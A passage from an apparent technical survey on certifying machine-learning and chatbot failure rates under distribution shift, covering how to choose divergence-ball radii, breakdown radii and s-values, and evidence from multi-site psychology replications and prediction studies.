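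Maia Polo and colleagues applied the method to credit records from Brazil, drawing 20,000 people for each month from August 2019 to May 2020. The outcome was whether a person would fall at least 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The distribution of financial features moved steadily away from that of the first month. From February 2020, when the outcome window began to include the pandemic, changes in how often people paid late made up a larger part of the total shift. They suggest that longer payment periods and lower interest rates caused this. A ball over inputs alone, with a radius based on the earlier drift in features, would not have covered this change in outcomes.

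KL can exaggerate such changes. When the regulator in the earlier example halves a recommended dose, an answer that was never correct becomes the only correct one, so $\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}$ is infinite even if the change affects only one question in a thousand.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the loss of performance instead of the distance. Let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the average loss on input $x$ under the old and new outcomes, and let $S$ be a distribution of inputs that can occur both in testing and in deployment. Then

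$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{outcomes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}.$$

The middle term compares outcomes only on inputs found in both populations, because the old data contain no outcomes for the kinds of people who appear only in the new one. In the paper's example, a model that predicts employment performs worse in Maryland than on its original data, and collecting more Maryland data is costly. If the middle term is large, reweighting the old data won't solve the problem, since the same inputs now lead to different outcomes.

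*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies this decomposition to tabular datasets using the WhyShift software package. It measures the shift in inputs separately, with an optimal-transport distance between datasets. Such a distance depends on how the analyst scales each column. If income is in dollars and age is in years, a difference of $1,000 in income counts as much as a difference of 1,000 years in age. A radius from one dataset is therefore meaningful for another only if both use the same columns and scaling.

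## Choosing the radius, or asking how large a shift the system can bear

A radius limits a shift that hasn't happened yet, so every way of choosing one assumes that the future will resemble some available evidence. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* notes that training data alone give no principled way to set the radius. The evidence can come from earlier shifts, a sample of deployment inputs, an imagined scenario or knowledge of exactly what will change.

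### Past shifts

Suppose the developer of the chatbot with $p = 0.001$ has compared the prompts from each of the last ten months with the test distribution. The KL divergences, in nats and in increasing order, are

$$0.010,\; 0.012,\; 0.015,\; 0.018,\; 0.021,\; 0.026,\; 0.030,\; 0.037,\; 0.050,\; 0.080.$$

If the radius is set to the largest value, the worst-case failure rate is 3.2%. At $q = 0.032$, the failures contribute 0.111 to the divergence and everything else contributes −0.031, for a total of 0.080.

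If next month is exchangeable with the ten earlier months, meaning that every ordering of the eleven divergences is equally likely, then its divergence exceeds all ten earlier ones with probability at most 1/11. The radius therefore covers next month's divergence with probability at least 10/11, or about 91%. Using the second-largest value, 0.050, as the radius would lower the bound to 2.3% and the coverage probability to 82%. Without further assumptions, 95% confidence requires 19 months of data, and 99% requires 99 months.

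These probabilities are for a single month. The largest of ten values covers all of the next twelve months with a probability of only 10/22, or 45%.

Sampling error in the failure rate lowers the confidence further. With the earlier 95% upper limit of 0.00118 on $p$, the bound at radius 0.080 rises to 3.3%. The limit on $p$ is wrong with probability at most 5% and the radius is too small with probability at most 9.1%, so the certificate holds next month with probability at least 86%.

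Exchangeability fails when a population drifts. In the Brazilian credit records described earlier, the features moved steadily away from the first month, so each new month tended to be further from it than any before. A developer who sees such a trend can extrapolate it, or retest the system and measure later shifts from the new reference distribution.

A radius meant only for sampling error is usually much too small to cover distribution shift. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a year of daily demand for a drinking water product. A month's average demand fell inside the previous month's 95% confidence interval in only 2 of 11 cases. If demand had not shifted and the days were independent, about 9 of the 11 would have.

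### Deployment samples, scenarios and couplings

A developer with unlabelled prompts from deployment can estimate the distance with the methods of the previous section, assuming that the correct answers haven't changed and that later traffic will resemble the sample. It is difficult to ensure that the estimate isn't too low, because classifiers give lower bounds on the divergence and no finite sample can give an upper bound on KL without further assumptions. Deployment might include a kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the sample and never occurs under the reference distribution, which would make KL infinite. Cauchois and colleagues think that reweighting by estimated probability ratios is probably impossible for high-dimensional inputs, and suggest matching summary statistics of the new inputs instead.

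A developer can set the radius without deployment data by writing down a stress scenario, which is a distribution they fear, and measuring its distance from the reference distribution. In the hospital example, the rise in dose questions gives a KL radius of 0.298, which leads to the 8.5% bound calculated earlier. This method assumes that the real shift will be no larger than the imagined one, though it may take a different form.

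Cauchois and colleagues tried something similar on nine regression datasets. They reweighted each test set along the direction in which its inputs varied most, at several strengths, and set the radius to roughly the median chi-square divergence of these shifts, 0.01 on their scale. Average coverage stayed above the 95% target on five datasets, although the reported divergences for those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65. These shifts were outside the ball, but they were not the worst shifts of their size. A median is still a weak choice for a guarantee, because about half the shifts used to set the radius lie outside the ball.

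Sometimes the developer knows how each old input turns into a new one. For example, a company that replaces the speech recognizer transcribing users' questions for a chatbot can run both recognizers on the same recordings and compare the transcripts. As with Blanchet and Murthy's insurer, the average distance between the paired transcripts under this pairing, or coupling, is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. If the transcripts differ by 0.3 edits on average, $W_1$ is at most 0.3 edits, apart from sampling error. If 12% differ at all, total variation is at most 0.12.

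A poor pairing makes the radius too large but never too small, an advantage over estimates from separate samples. The radius in the example covers only the shift caused by the new recognizer. If the users or their questions also change, the total shift can be larger.

### Differences within the test data

Cauchois and colleagues also propose estimating plausible shifts from the test data alone. They reason that future data could differ from the whole test set as much as parts of the test set already do. They pick a direction in the space of inputs, such as patient age, and consider every age range that contains at least, say, a third of the data. They find the threshold at which prediction sets keep their coverage even in the worst such range, and then find the radius that would give the same threshold.

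One version samples the many possible directions at random and requires coverage for most of them. A faster version uses regression to find a direction in which the prediction errors grow. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, the faster version finds the worst direction, but they call their way of choosing the amount of shift a heuristic.

The same idea works for a fixed failure rate. In the earlier example with three groups of users, the overall failure rate is 0.57%, and the worst group, with 10% of prompts, has a rate of 4%. A KL radius of 0.044 raises the bound to 4%, so it covers every mixture of the groups. Yet a population consisting only of the worst group is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from the reference distribution. The smaller radius is enough because it measures only the change in how often the system fails. A radius chosen this way therefore can't be compared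 with a measured shift in the inputs.

Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on real shifts, using new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that other researchers had collected by following the original procedures. Standard conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. Each way of estimating the radius raised coverage without making the prediction sets much larger. This is encouraging because the new images did not come from a subset of the old ones, but a change unlike any variation in the test data could still exceed the radius.

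### Calibration work from 2026

In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) prove how large a ball's radius must be for it to contain the true distribution. They start with a forecast that gives a probability distribution, such as one over the possible durations of a power outage. For each outage in a held-out set, they record the probability the forecast gave to a duration no longer than the actual one. If the forecast is right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the method learns how they deviate from this even spread under different conditions and uses this to reshape both the forecast and the Wasserstein ball around it.

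The reshaped ball contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if its radius is

$$\varepsilon = \Delta\left(r_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2m}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the range of possible outcomes, $m$ is the number of outcomes simulated from the forecast, and $r_n$ bounds the error in the learned correction with probability at least $1-\alpha/2$. For outages capped at 48 hours, with $\alpha = 0.1$, 10,000 simulated outcomes and $r_n = 0.05$, the radius is about 3 hours on the original forecast's scale, of which 2.4 hours come from the correction and 0.65 from the simulation.

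The theorem requires held-out data from the distribution that the ball is meant to contain, so it covers errors in the forecast but not a later shift. In an application to outages in Indianapolis between 2014 and 2024, Zhou and colleagues instead tuned the radius for 90% coverage over the preceding 12 months. Their method usually led to lower and steadier costs than a fixed forecast, but its protection against future shifts also depends on the coming months resembling the past year.

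*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* compares two methods for making a decision when the size of a shift is known but its direction is not. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case loss in a Wasserstein ball. Robust satisficing fixes a tolerable loss and limits how fast the loss can rise above it as the distribution moves away. For the first method, the paper bounds the extra loss after a shift by a sum that includes a Lipschitz constant times the distance from the ball to the deployment distribution, and a penalty that grows with the radius. Setting the radius to the known size of the shift makes the distance term zero, whatever the direction.

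In simulations, a retailer stocked two products, and average demand then moved a known distance in one of 500 random directions. Robust optimization generally lost less than satisficing, which did worse overall than ignoring the shift. But in some directions, robust optimization did worse than ignoring the shift. Robust optimization stocked more of the product whose shortages cost more, which helped if demand for that product rose but could hurt if demand rose mainly for the other.

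The ball in this simulation contained only normal distributions with different means. With an unrestricted $W_1$ ball, the method would have chosen the same stock as ordinary optimization, so the result depended on which shifts the ball allowed as well as on its radius.

Overestimating the shift can also raise costs. In a second simulation with ten stores, robust optimization produced orders that were far too large when initial stock was cheap and the assumed shift was too large, and it cost more than ignoring the shift. For a finished system, though, too large a radius only loosens the certificate.

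### The breakdown radius

Instead of choosing a radius first, a developer can fix an unacceptable failure rate $\alpha$ and find the smallest shift that reaches it. For an f-divergence, this breakdown radius is

$$\min\{D_f(Q\,\Vert\,P) : Q(A)\ge\alpha\} = d_f(\alpha\,\Vert\,p),$$

the binary divergence between the limit and the tested failure rate. For the chatbot with $p = 0.001$ and a limit of 1%, the KL value is

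$$0.01\ln 10 + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.0230 - 0.0090 = 0.014 \text{ nats}.$$

| Failure rate in testing | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.148 | 0.367 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.262 | 0.596 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 0.492 | 1.056 |

Making failures 1,000 times rarer raises the breakdown radius for a 1% limit only about sixfold, because $p$ enters through its logarithm.

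If only an upper confidence limit on $p$ is known, putting it into the formula gives a lower confidence limit on the breakdown radius. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit of 0.0003 gives a lower limit of 0.025 nats on the radius at which the failure rate could reach 1%. Using the observed rate of zero would give an infinite radius, as if no amount of reweighting could cause a failure.

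### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, apply the same idea to statistical findings. They look for the smallest KL shift that brings a statistic, such as a regression slope or the effect of a treatment, to zero. The s-value is $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ for that shift. It is close to 1 if a tiny shift is enough and 0 if no reweighting can do it. For the average of a quantity $Z$, it is

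$$s = \inf_{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big],$$

which a computer can find by searching over one number. If $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, minus the limit $\alpha$, the s-value is the breakdown radius on another scale. For the chatbot and a 1% limit, it is 0.986.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking. They suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but say the threshold should generally depend on the expected shift. A value of 0.6 corresponds to 0.51 nats, so seven of the nine entries in the table would trigger the warning, including two of the three for a system that fails once in a million prompts.

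Anscombe's quartet illustrates the measure with four small datasets that have nearly the same regression slope and p-value but look completely different when plotted. Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The second dataset follows a curve, so its slope depends on which part of the curve has the most data. In the fourth, a single point determines whether there is a slope at all. Its s-value of 0 indicates perfect stability only because reweighting can't add new points.

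A directional s-value allows only the distribution of a chosen variable to change, so it can distinguish systems with the same overall failure rate. For the chatbot with three groups of users, a KL shift of 0.0013 nats can raise the failure rate from 0.57% to 1%. If only the groups' shares can change, reaching 1% takes 0.055 nats. A second chatbot that failed on 0.57% of prompts in every group would have the same overall breakdown radius, but no change in the shares could raise its failure rate.

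Gupta and Rothenhäusler used directional values to decide what data to collect about a new population. They analysed a job programme with 722 participants, which raised yearly earnings by an estimated $820 on average. The estimate was most sensitive to changes in the distributions of age, education and earlier earnings. They then predicted the effect in a different part of the data, where participants differed in several ways. Reweighting the original data to match the new group's averages for just those three variables gave a smaller error than using the original estimate.

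### Estimating stability for graded costs

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, study the smallest KL shift that raises an average cost $R$ to a limit $y$. It equals

$$I_y = \sup_\lambda\left\{\lambda y - \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]\right\}.$$

The worst-case shift multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$ at the best $\lambda$, so outcomes with the highest $R$ gain the most weight. The estimator replaces the expectation with a sample average.

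How well this works depends on the limit $y$. Namkoong and colleagues consider unbounded losses with tails similar to those of a gamma distribution with mean $\mu$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when $y$ is below $2\mu$ and like $n^{-\mu/y}$ above that. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data when $y$ is below $2\mu$, 10,000 times as much at $4\mu$, and 10 billion times as much at $10\mu$. They prove that no other estimator can do substantially better over the whole class. This change of rate doesn't apply to yes/no failures, whose losses are bounded, although very rare failures cause the zero-count problem described above.

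They compared three ways of scheduling jobs on a single server, where the penalty for a job grows with the square of the time it spends in the system. The first was a simple rule that weighs the rising penalty for delay against how quickly the server can finish each type of job, the second was a neural network trained in the simulator, and the third served jobs in order of arrival. They set the limit at about twice the neural network's average penalty and simulated 100,000 runs of each.

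| Scheduling method | Average cost | Smallest KL shift that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Order of arrival | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The neural network had the lowest average cost, but the simple rule was slightly more stable, and its lead in stability grew at higher limits. Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five changes, such as a sudden increase in arrivals and a gradual slowdown in service, and the simple rule was considerably more robust than the neural network. They had designed these changes themselves, but the simple rule also had the better stability estimates, which used only data from before the changes.

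### When inputs can move as well

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow the adversary to reweight inputs and move them at the same time. The penalty for moving an input is $\theta_1$ times the squared distance, weighted by the input's new probability. The penalty for reweighting is $\theta_2$ times a divergence such as KL. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, the adversary can only reweight inputs, as in the s-value. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, the adversary can only move them, which is a transport problem.

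For yes/no failures, let $d^*(x)$ be the smallest squared distance from $x$ to a failing input. With KL, the lowest total cost of reaching a failure rate of $\alpha$ is

$$\sup_{h\ge0}\left\{h\alpha - \theta_2\ln\mathbb{E}_P\left[\exp\left(\frac{(h-\theta_1 d^*(X))^+}{\theta_2}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

Suppose two systems both fail on 0.1% of inputs. In the first, another 2% of inputs lie at a squared distance of 0.1 from failure and the rest are far from it. In the second, all the other inputs are far from failure. With $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 2$ and a failure-rate limit of 1%, the criterion is about 0.0018 for the first system and 0.028 for the second. Reweighting alone gives both systems a breakdown radius of 0.014 nats, even though the criterion differs by a factor of about sixteen.

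The difference depends on the two weights. With $\theta_1 = 200$ and $\theta_2$ still 2, moving inputs would be penalised more heavily than reweighting, and the systems would score the same. Choosing the weights therefore involves a judgement about which kind of change is more likely, much as choosing a radius does. Blanchet and colleagues use the criterion to compare models that predict income, health insurance and COVID-19 mortality, and to find the features to which a model is most sensitive. As with Wasserstein bounds, a search that misses nearby failures makes a neural network look more stable than it is.

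### Judging whether the shift is plausible

Using a breakdown radius still requires judging which shifts are plausible. The worst-case failure rate in a ball stays below $\alpha$ exactly when the ball's radius is below the breakdown radius, so both numbers describe the same curve of worst-case failure rate against radius. But the developer can report a breakdown radius without knowing where the system will be used, and each operator can compare it with local evidence.

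For the chatbot with $p = 0.001$, the breakdown radius for a 5% limit is 0.148 nats, nearly twice the largest of the ten monthly shifts. For a 1% limit it is 0.014 nats, and the shifts in eight of the ten months were larger. The chatbot's failure rate could still have stayed well below 1% in all of those months. The hospital's shift was about 21 times the breakdown radius for the 1% limit, yet it raised the failure rate only to 1.0%. A small breakdown radius is therefore weak evidence of danger, though a large one is some evidence of safety.

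Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Critics suggested that some unmeasured factor, such as a hormone, might explain the link, but its effect would have had to be unrealistically strong. A doctor could judge whether such an effect was plausible, but it is harder to judge whether a KL shift of 0.014 nats is realistic, especially as the smallest shift that raises the failure rate to 1% simply makes every failing prompt ten times as common. Directional versions help because they raise questions an operator can answer, such as whether the third group of users could grow from 10% to 21% of prompts.

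Breakdown radii can rank systems without a judgement about how large future shifts will be. For yes/no failures and unrestricted reweighting, this ranking matches the one by tested failure rate, so the radii add no information. They are informative when losses are graded, as in the scheduling experiment, when only certain variables can shift, or when inputs can move. In those cases the ranking can also depend on the chosen limit, so it helps to compare systems at several limits, as Namkoong and colleagues did.

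## Do the bounds match what happened? Evidence from repeated studies

A worst-case bound covers populations that the developer hasn't tested, so checking it requires results from some of those populations. Researchers constructed most of the shifts in the experiments described earlier, but repeated studies provide natural ones. When many laboratories run the same experiment, an analyst can calculate a bound from one laboratory's data and compare it with the other laboratories' results.

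In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) did this with 680 studies from 65 sites. Each study tests one of 25 hypotheses at one site. The data come from two psychology projects, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project, in which research groups around the world ran the same experiments. The design largely removes publication bias and keeps procedures as similar as possible, so the remaining shifts are mostly unintended.

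Each ordered pair of sites provides a test. The analyst has participants' characteristics, such as age, from both sites, but their responses only from the first. Each hypothesis was tested at about 27 sites on average, which gives several hundred pairs, although these are not independent because they share sites. Nobody knows the true average effect at the second site, so the analyst aims for an interval that contains that site's estimate in 95% of pairs.

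### Coverage and width

Intervals that assume no shift allow only for sampling error, and they contained the second site's estimate in fewer than 95% of pairs. Intervals that assume covariate shift also fell short of 95%. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler built these by reweighting the first site's participants to resemble the second site's, using two standard methods. Reweighting did not reliably bring the two sites' estimates closer together. The outcomes for people with the same recorded characteristics must therefore have differed between sites, which is a conditional shift. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) had earlier separated covariate shift from conditional shift as sources of disagreement between original studies and their replications, in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*.

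The worst-case interval allows for both kinds of shift. The analyst first reweights for the participants' characteristics, then finds the lowest and highest average effects within a KL ball around the reweighted distribution. Ai and Ren (2024) combine reweighting with an f-divergence ball in the same way to build prediction intervals for individual outcomes.

In the main test, the radius was the 99th percentile of the estimated divergences over all pairs of sites. Calculating it requires the outcomes at the second site, which a real user wouldn't have. The intervals covered the second site's estimates, as expected with such a large radius, but they were too wide. In further tests, the radius came from data on other hypotheses or other sites, which a real user could have. The intervals were still too wide, so the unrealistic choice of radius doesn't explain their width.

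A formula in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, by Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), shows how quickly such intervals grow. For $n$ normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation 1, the interval

$$\text{sample mean} \pm \left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n} + \sqrt{2\rho}\right)$$

contains the new mean with at least 95% probability for every distribution in a KL ball of radius $\rho$. A radius of 0.02 adds 0.2 standard deviations on each side, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect, and a radius of 0.1 adds 0.45.

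### Predicting the hidden shift from the visible one

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler propose estimating the size of the conditional shift from the covariate shift. Let $\phi$ be what each participant contributes to the estimated effect, and let $\mu_P(X)$ be its average at the first site among people with characteristics $X$. The difference between the sites is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_P[\phi] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_P(X)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P(X)]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi-\mu_P(X)]}_{\text{conditional shift}}.$$

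The analyst can estimate the first term but not the second. To compare the two kinds of shift, they put both on a standard scale. They divide the conditional shift by $s$, the standard deviation of $\phi-\mu_P(X)$ at the first site. For each of $L$ recorded characteristics, they also take the difference between the two sites' averages and divide it by the standard deviation at the first site. If these standardized differences are $d_1,\dots,d_L$, the covariate shift is their root mean square,

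$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2+\dots+d_L^2}{L}}.$$

On this scale, the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift, which suggests a simple interval, the reweighted estimate plus or minus $t_X s$. The pattern did not appear with measures that depend on the units of the outcome or whose estimates are unstable.

Suppose the reweighted effect is 0.30, $s$ is 1.2, and the sites differ by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 standard deviations on three characteristics. Then $t_X$ is 0.13 and the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.46. For normal outcomes, a KL ball gives an interval this narrow only if its radius is below 0.009.

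An analyst who has results for other hypotheses at the same sites can also estimate the usual range of the conditional shift relative to $t_X$, and use that range instead of plus or minus 1. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler show coverage and width as bar charts without printing the values. The overall results are as follows.

| Interval | Coverage, with a target of 95% | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes no shift | Too low | Sampling error only |
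| Assumes covariate shift only | Too low | Sampling error after reweighting |
| Worst case in a KL ball | High | Too wide |
| Plus or minus $t_X s$ | High | Narrower than the worst case |
| Ratio estimated from other hypotheses | Close to 95% | Much narrower than the worst case |

The rule based on $t_X$ is an empirical regularity, so, unlike the worst-case interval, it doesn't guarantee coverage for every shift of a given size.

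### A model of many small random changes

The pattern would make sense if sites differed in many small, accidental ways, such as slightly different instructions or a different time of year. *Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2022) models this by dividing the possible observations into $m$ pieces of equal probability. The model gives each piece an independent random weight $W_j$ and multiplies the piece's probability by $W_j$ divided by the average weight. The data are then an ordinary sample from the perturbed distribution.

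The perturbation has no preferred direction, so a sample average is still right on average, but it varies more. For any quantity with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of its average over $n$ observations is approximately

$$\frac{\delta^2\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \delta^2 = 1 + \frac{n}{m}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\mathbb{E}[W]^2}.$$

Because the factor $\delta^2$ is the same for every quantity, an analyst can estimate it from quantities whose averages in the new population are known and apply it to one whose average is unknown. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that a single factor of this kind follows from a symmetry assumption, regardless of the details of the weights.

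Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe the calculation. For each of $K$ features with known averages $\mu_k$ in the new population, the analyst computes the squared gap between the sample and population averages, in units of its ordinary standard error. The mean of these squares estimates $\delta^2$:

$$\hat\delta^2 = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{n(\bar X_k-\mu_k)^2}{s_k^2}, \qquad \text{interval: } \hat\theta \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\delta\,\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

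Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of 10,000 test prompts, and that five features of these prompts, such as length, differ from their deployment averages by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 standard errors. Then $\hat\delta^2$ is $(4+9+16+25+36)/5 = 18$, so the 10,000 prompts give about as much information as 560 drawn from deployment. The ordinary interval for the failure rate is 19.2% to 20.8%. The adjusted interval is 15.6% to 24.4%. It uses a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96 because five features give only a rough estimate of $\delta$.

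If no deployment averages are known, the analyst can compare several estimates of the same quantity that would agree if there were no shift, such as regressions that adjust for different variables. Disagreement beyond sampling error gives an estimate of $\delta$. The estimates must use the data in substantially different ways, because near-copies would agree no matter how large the shift was.

*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) extends the model to several datasets and tests it on gene activity in human tissues. Under the model, standardized differences between two tissues should follow a normal distribution. The differences were close to normal across 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of genes, with part of the brain's cortex as the target tissue.

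With a single source dataset, their interval is the estimate plus or minus $1.96\,t_X$ standard deviations. Relative to $t_X$, this is nearly twice as wide as the rule from the replication data. If hidden and visible shifts were equally strong, the hidden one would exceed $t_X$ in about a third of cases. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler explain that the hidden shift should be weaker because part of the variation in responses comes from the random assignment of participants to treatments, which doesn't change between sites.

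### Why the worst case is so much wider

The random model also explains the width of the KL intervals. Suppose a chatbot receives 400 equally common kinds of prompt, and each kind's share changes independently, with a standard deviation of half its old value. The chi-square divergence between the old and new distributions is then about 0.25. The typical change in an average is only $0.5/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.025 standard deviations, because the changes mostly cancel out.

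If the chatbot fails on 20% of prompts, a 95% interval under the random model is 18% to 22%. The worst case in a chi-square ball of radius 0.25 is 40%, which an adversary reaches by doubling the probability of every failing prompt. Both calculations allow the same amount of change, but the adversary's changes all raise the failure rate. With 1,600 kinds of prompt, the random interval would be half as wide, but the worst case would still be 40%.

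For this reason, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann argue that many findings look unstable in a worst-case analysis because the analysis is too conservative. Jeong and Rothenhäusler limit their argument to small errors in data collection, which they do not believe are adversarial. When errors are of this kind, the random model gives a more informative interval. The replication data suggest that errors are often of this kind when laboratories try to follow the same protocol.

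### When the change has a direction

The random model did not fit the hospital in the first example. Dose questions made up 2% of the test prompts, or 8 of the 400 kinds. Under the model, their share after the shift would be between 1.3% and 2.7% with 95% probability. The actual share was 20%, because the chatbot's new users were medical staff. If the failures were spread evenly over dose questions, the model would put the failure rate between 0.07% and 0.13%, but the true rate was 1.0%. A KL ball of radius 0.298 gives a much looser limit of 8.5%, which held.

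The random interval's 95% is an average over possible shifts and samples, so it gives no guarantee for a particular deployment whose users someone has chosen. A worst-case bound also holds for that deployment if its distribution lies in the ball. This advantage is smaller when a new population brings inputs that never occurred in testing, because neither the random model nor a KL ball allows for them.

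Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler warn that their pattern may not carry over if sites change how they recruit participants. For example, a site that switches from students in a laboratory to paid volunteers online could closely match the old age and gender mix but attract people who pay less attention. This would produce a large hidden shift despite a small visible one.

Some later work combines the two views. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) allows for a systematic shift in characteristics and random changes everywhere else, and tests this on pairs of sites from three sources. A purely random shift is plausible for the first source, the Pipeline data, but investigators deliberately chose diverse sites for the second. The third compares incomes across US states, which the paper describes as the hardest shifts to model. The paper reports that its methods performed robustly even on data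 that didn't fit their assumptions well. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead uses the worst case to plan experiments, choosing sites that limit the largest error over a set of directed shifts.

### Prediction models at new sites

Fewer studies test worst-case bounds on trained models after natural shifts. Long and colleagues did so using nuScenes, a collection of recorded traffic scenes. A model predicts how road users will move, and a conformal method draws a region around each prediction that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The researchers calibrated the regions on road users who were going straight and tested them on others who were turning.

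| Allowance for shift | Average coverage | Radius of the region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| Every error may grow by 8 m | 91.8% | 31.1 m |
| Errors may grow by 5 m, and 5% of cases may change arbitrarily | 90.5% to 96.9%, depending on the method | 30.2 to 36.7 m |

Turning generally makes the model's errors larger, so this is a directed shift, and the worst-case methods handled it. But the regions had to grow by about half or more, and a planner may find a 31-metre margin hard to use. The result also depends on a large enough allowance, which is easier to set when the kind of shift is known in advance.

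Medical studies check whether distance from the development data is associated with worse predictions, without computing a worst case. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compared six groups of surgical patients and found that predicted risks matched actual outcomes less well as the groups became less similar. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), prediction error rose with patients' dissimilarity from the development data at every hospital, but more steeply at some than at others. A measured distance is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't determine how much worse a model will perform.

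Methods that predict a model's accuracy directly have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on artificially corrupted data, which most earlier studies had used, but did not work well on varied natural shifts. Success on artificial shifts is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in deployment.

A system that makes decisions can also cause distribution shift. A treatment policy changes which states patients reach, so even a model that transfers well at first may soon face cases unlike those in its data. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends basing the set of possible shifts on observed or clinically plausible changes, and warns that a worst case gives "false comfort" if the set excludes the actual shift.

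### From average effects to failure rates

The replication studies measured average effects, to which nearly every participant contributes. Rare failures may all come from a few kinds of input, so random changes have less chance to cancel out. Suppose a chatbot fails on only one of the 400 kinds of prompt, and it fails on 40% of the prompts of that kind, for an overall failure rate of 0.1%. The random-shift formula gives an interval from below zero to 0.25%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the normal approximation doesn't hold here. The failure rate is proportional to the share of that one kind of prompt, and if that share grew fivefold, the rate would be 0.5%.

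The narrow intervals from the replication data are therefore most relevant to common failures spread over many kinds of input, in deployments where users and procedures stay much the same. They offer little support for a low bound on rare failures or on failures that people try to cause.

No published study appears to have repeated this test for a deployed language model, by calculating a bound at each of many sites and checking it against the failures counted at the others. The main obstacle is the number of labelled outputs required. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 20% of its true value, each hospital would have to check 100,000 outputs, or two million across 20 hospitals. For a failure rate of 5%, about 2,000 outputs per hospital would give the same relative precision.
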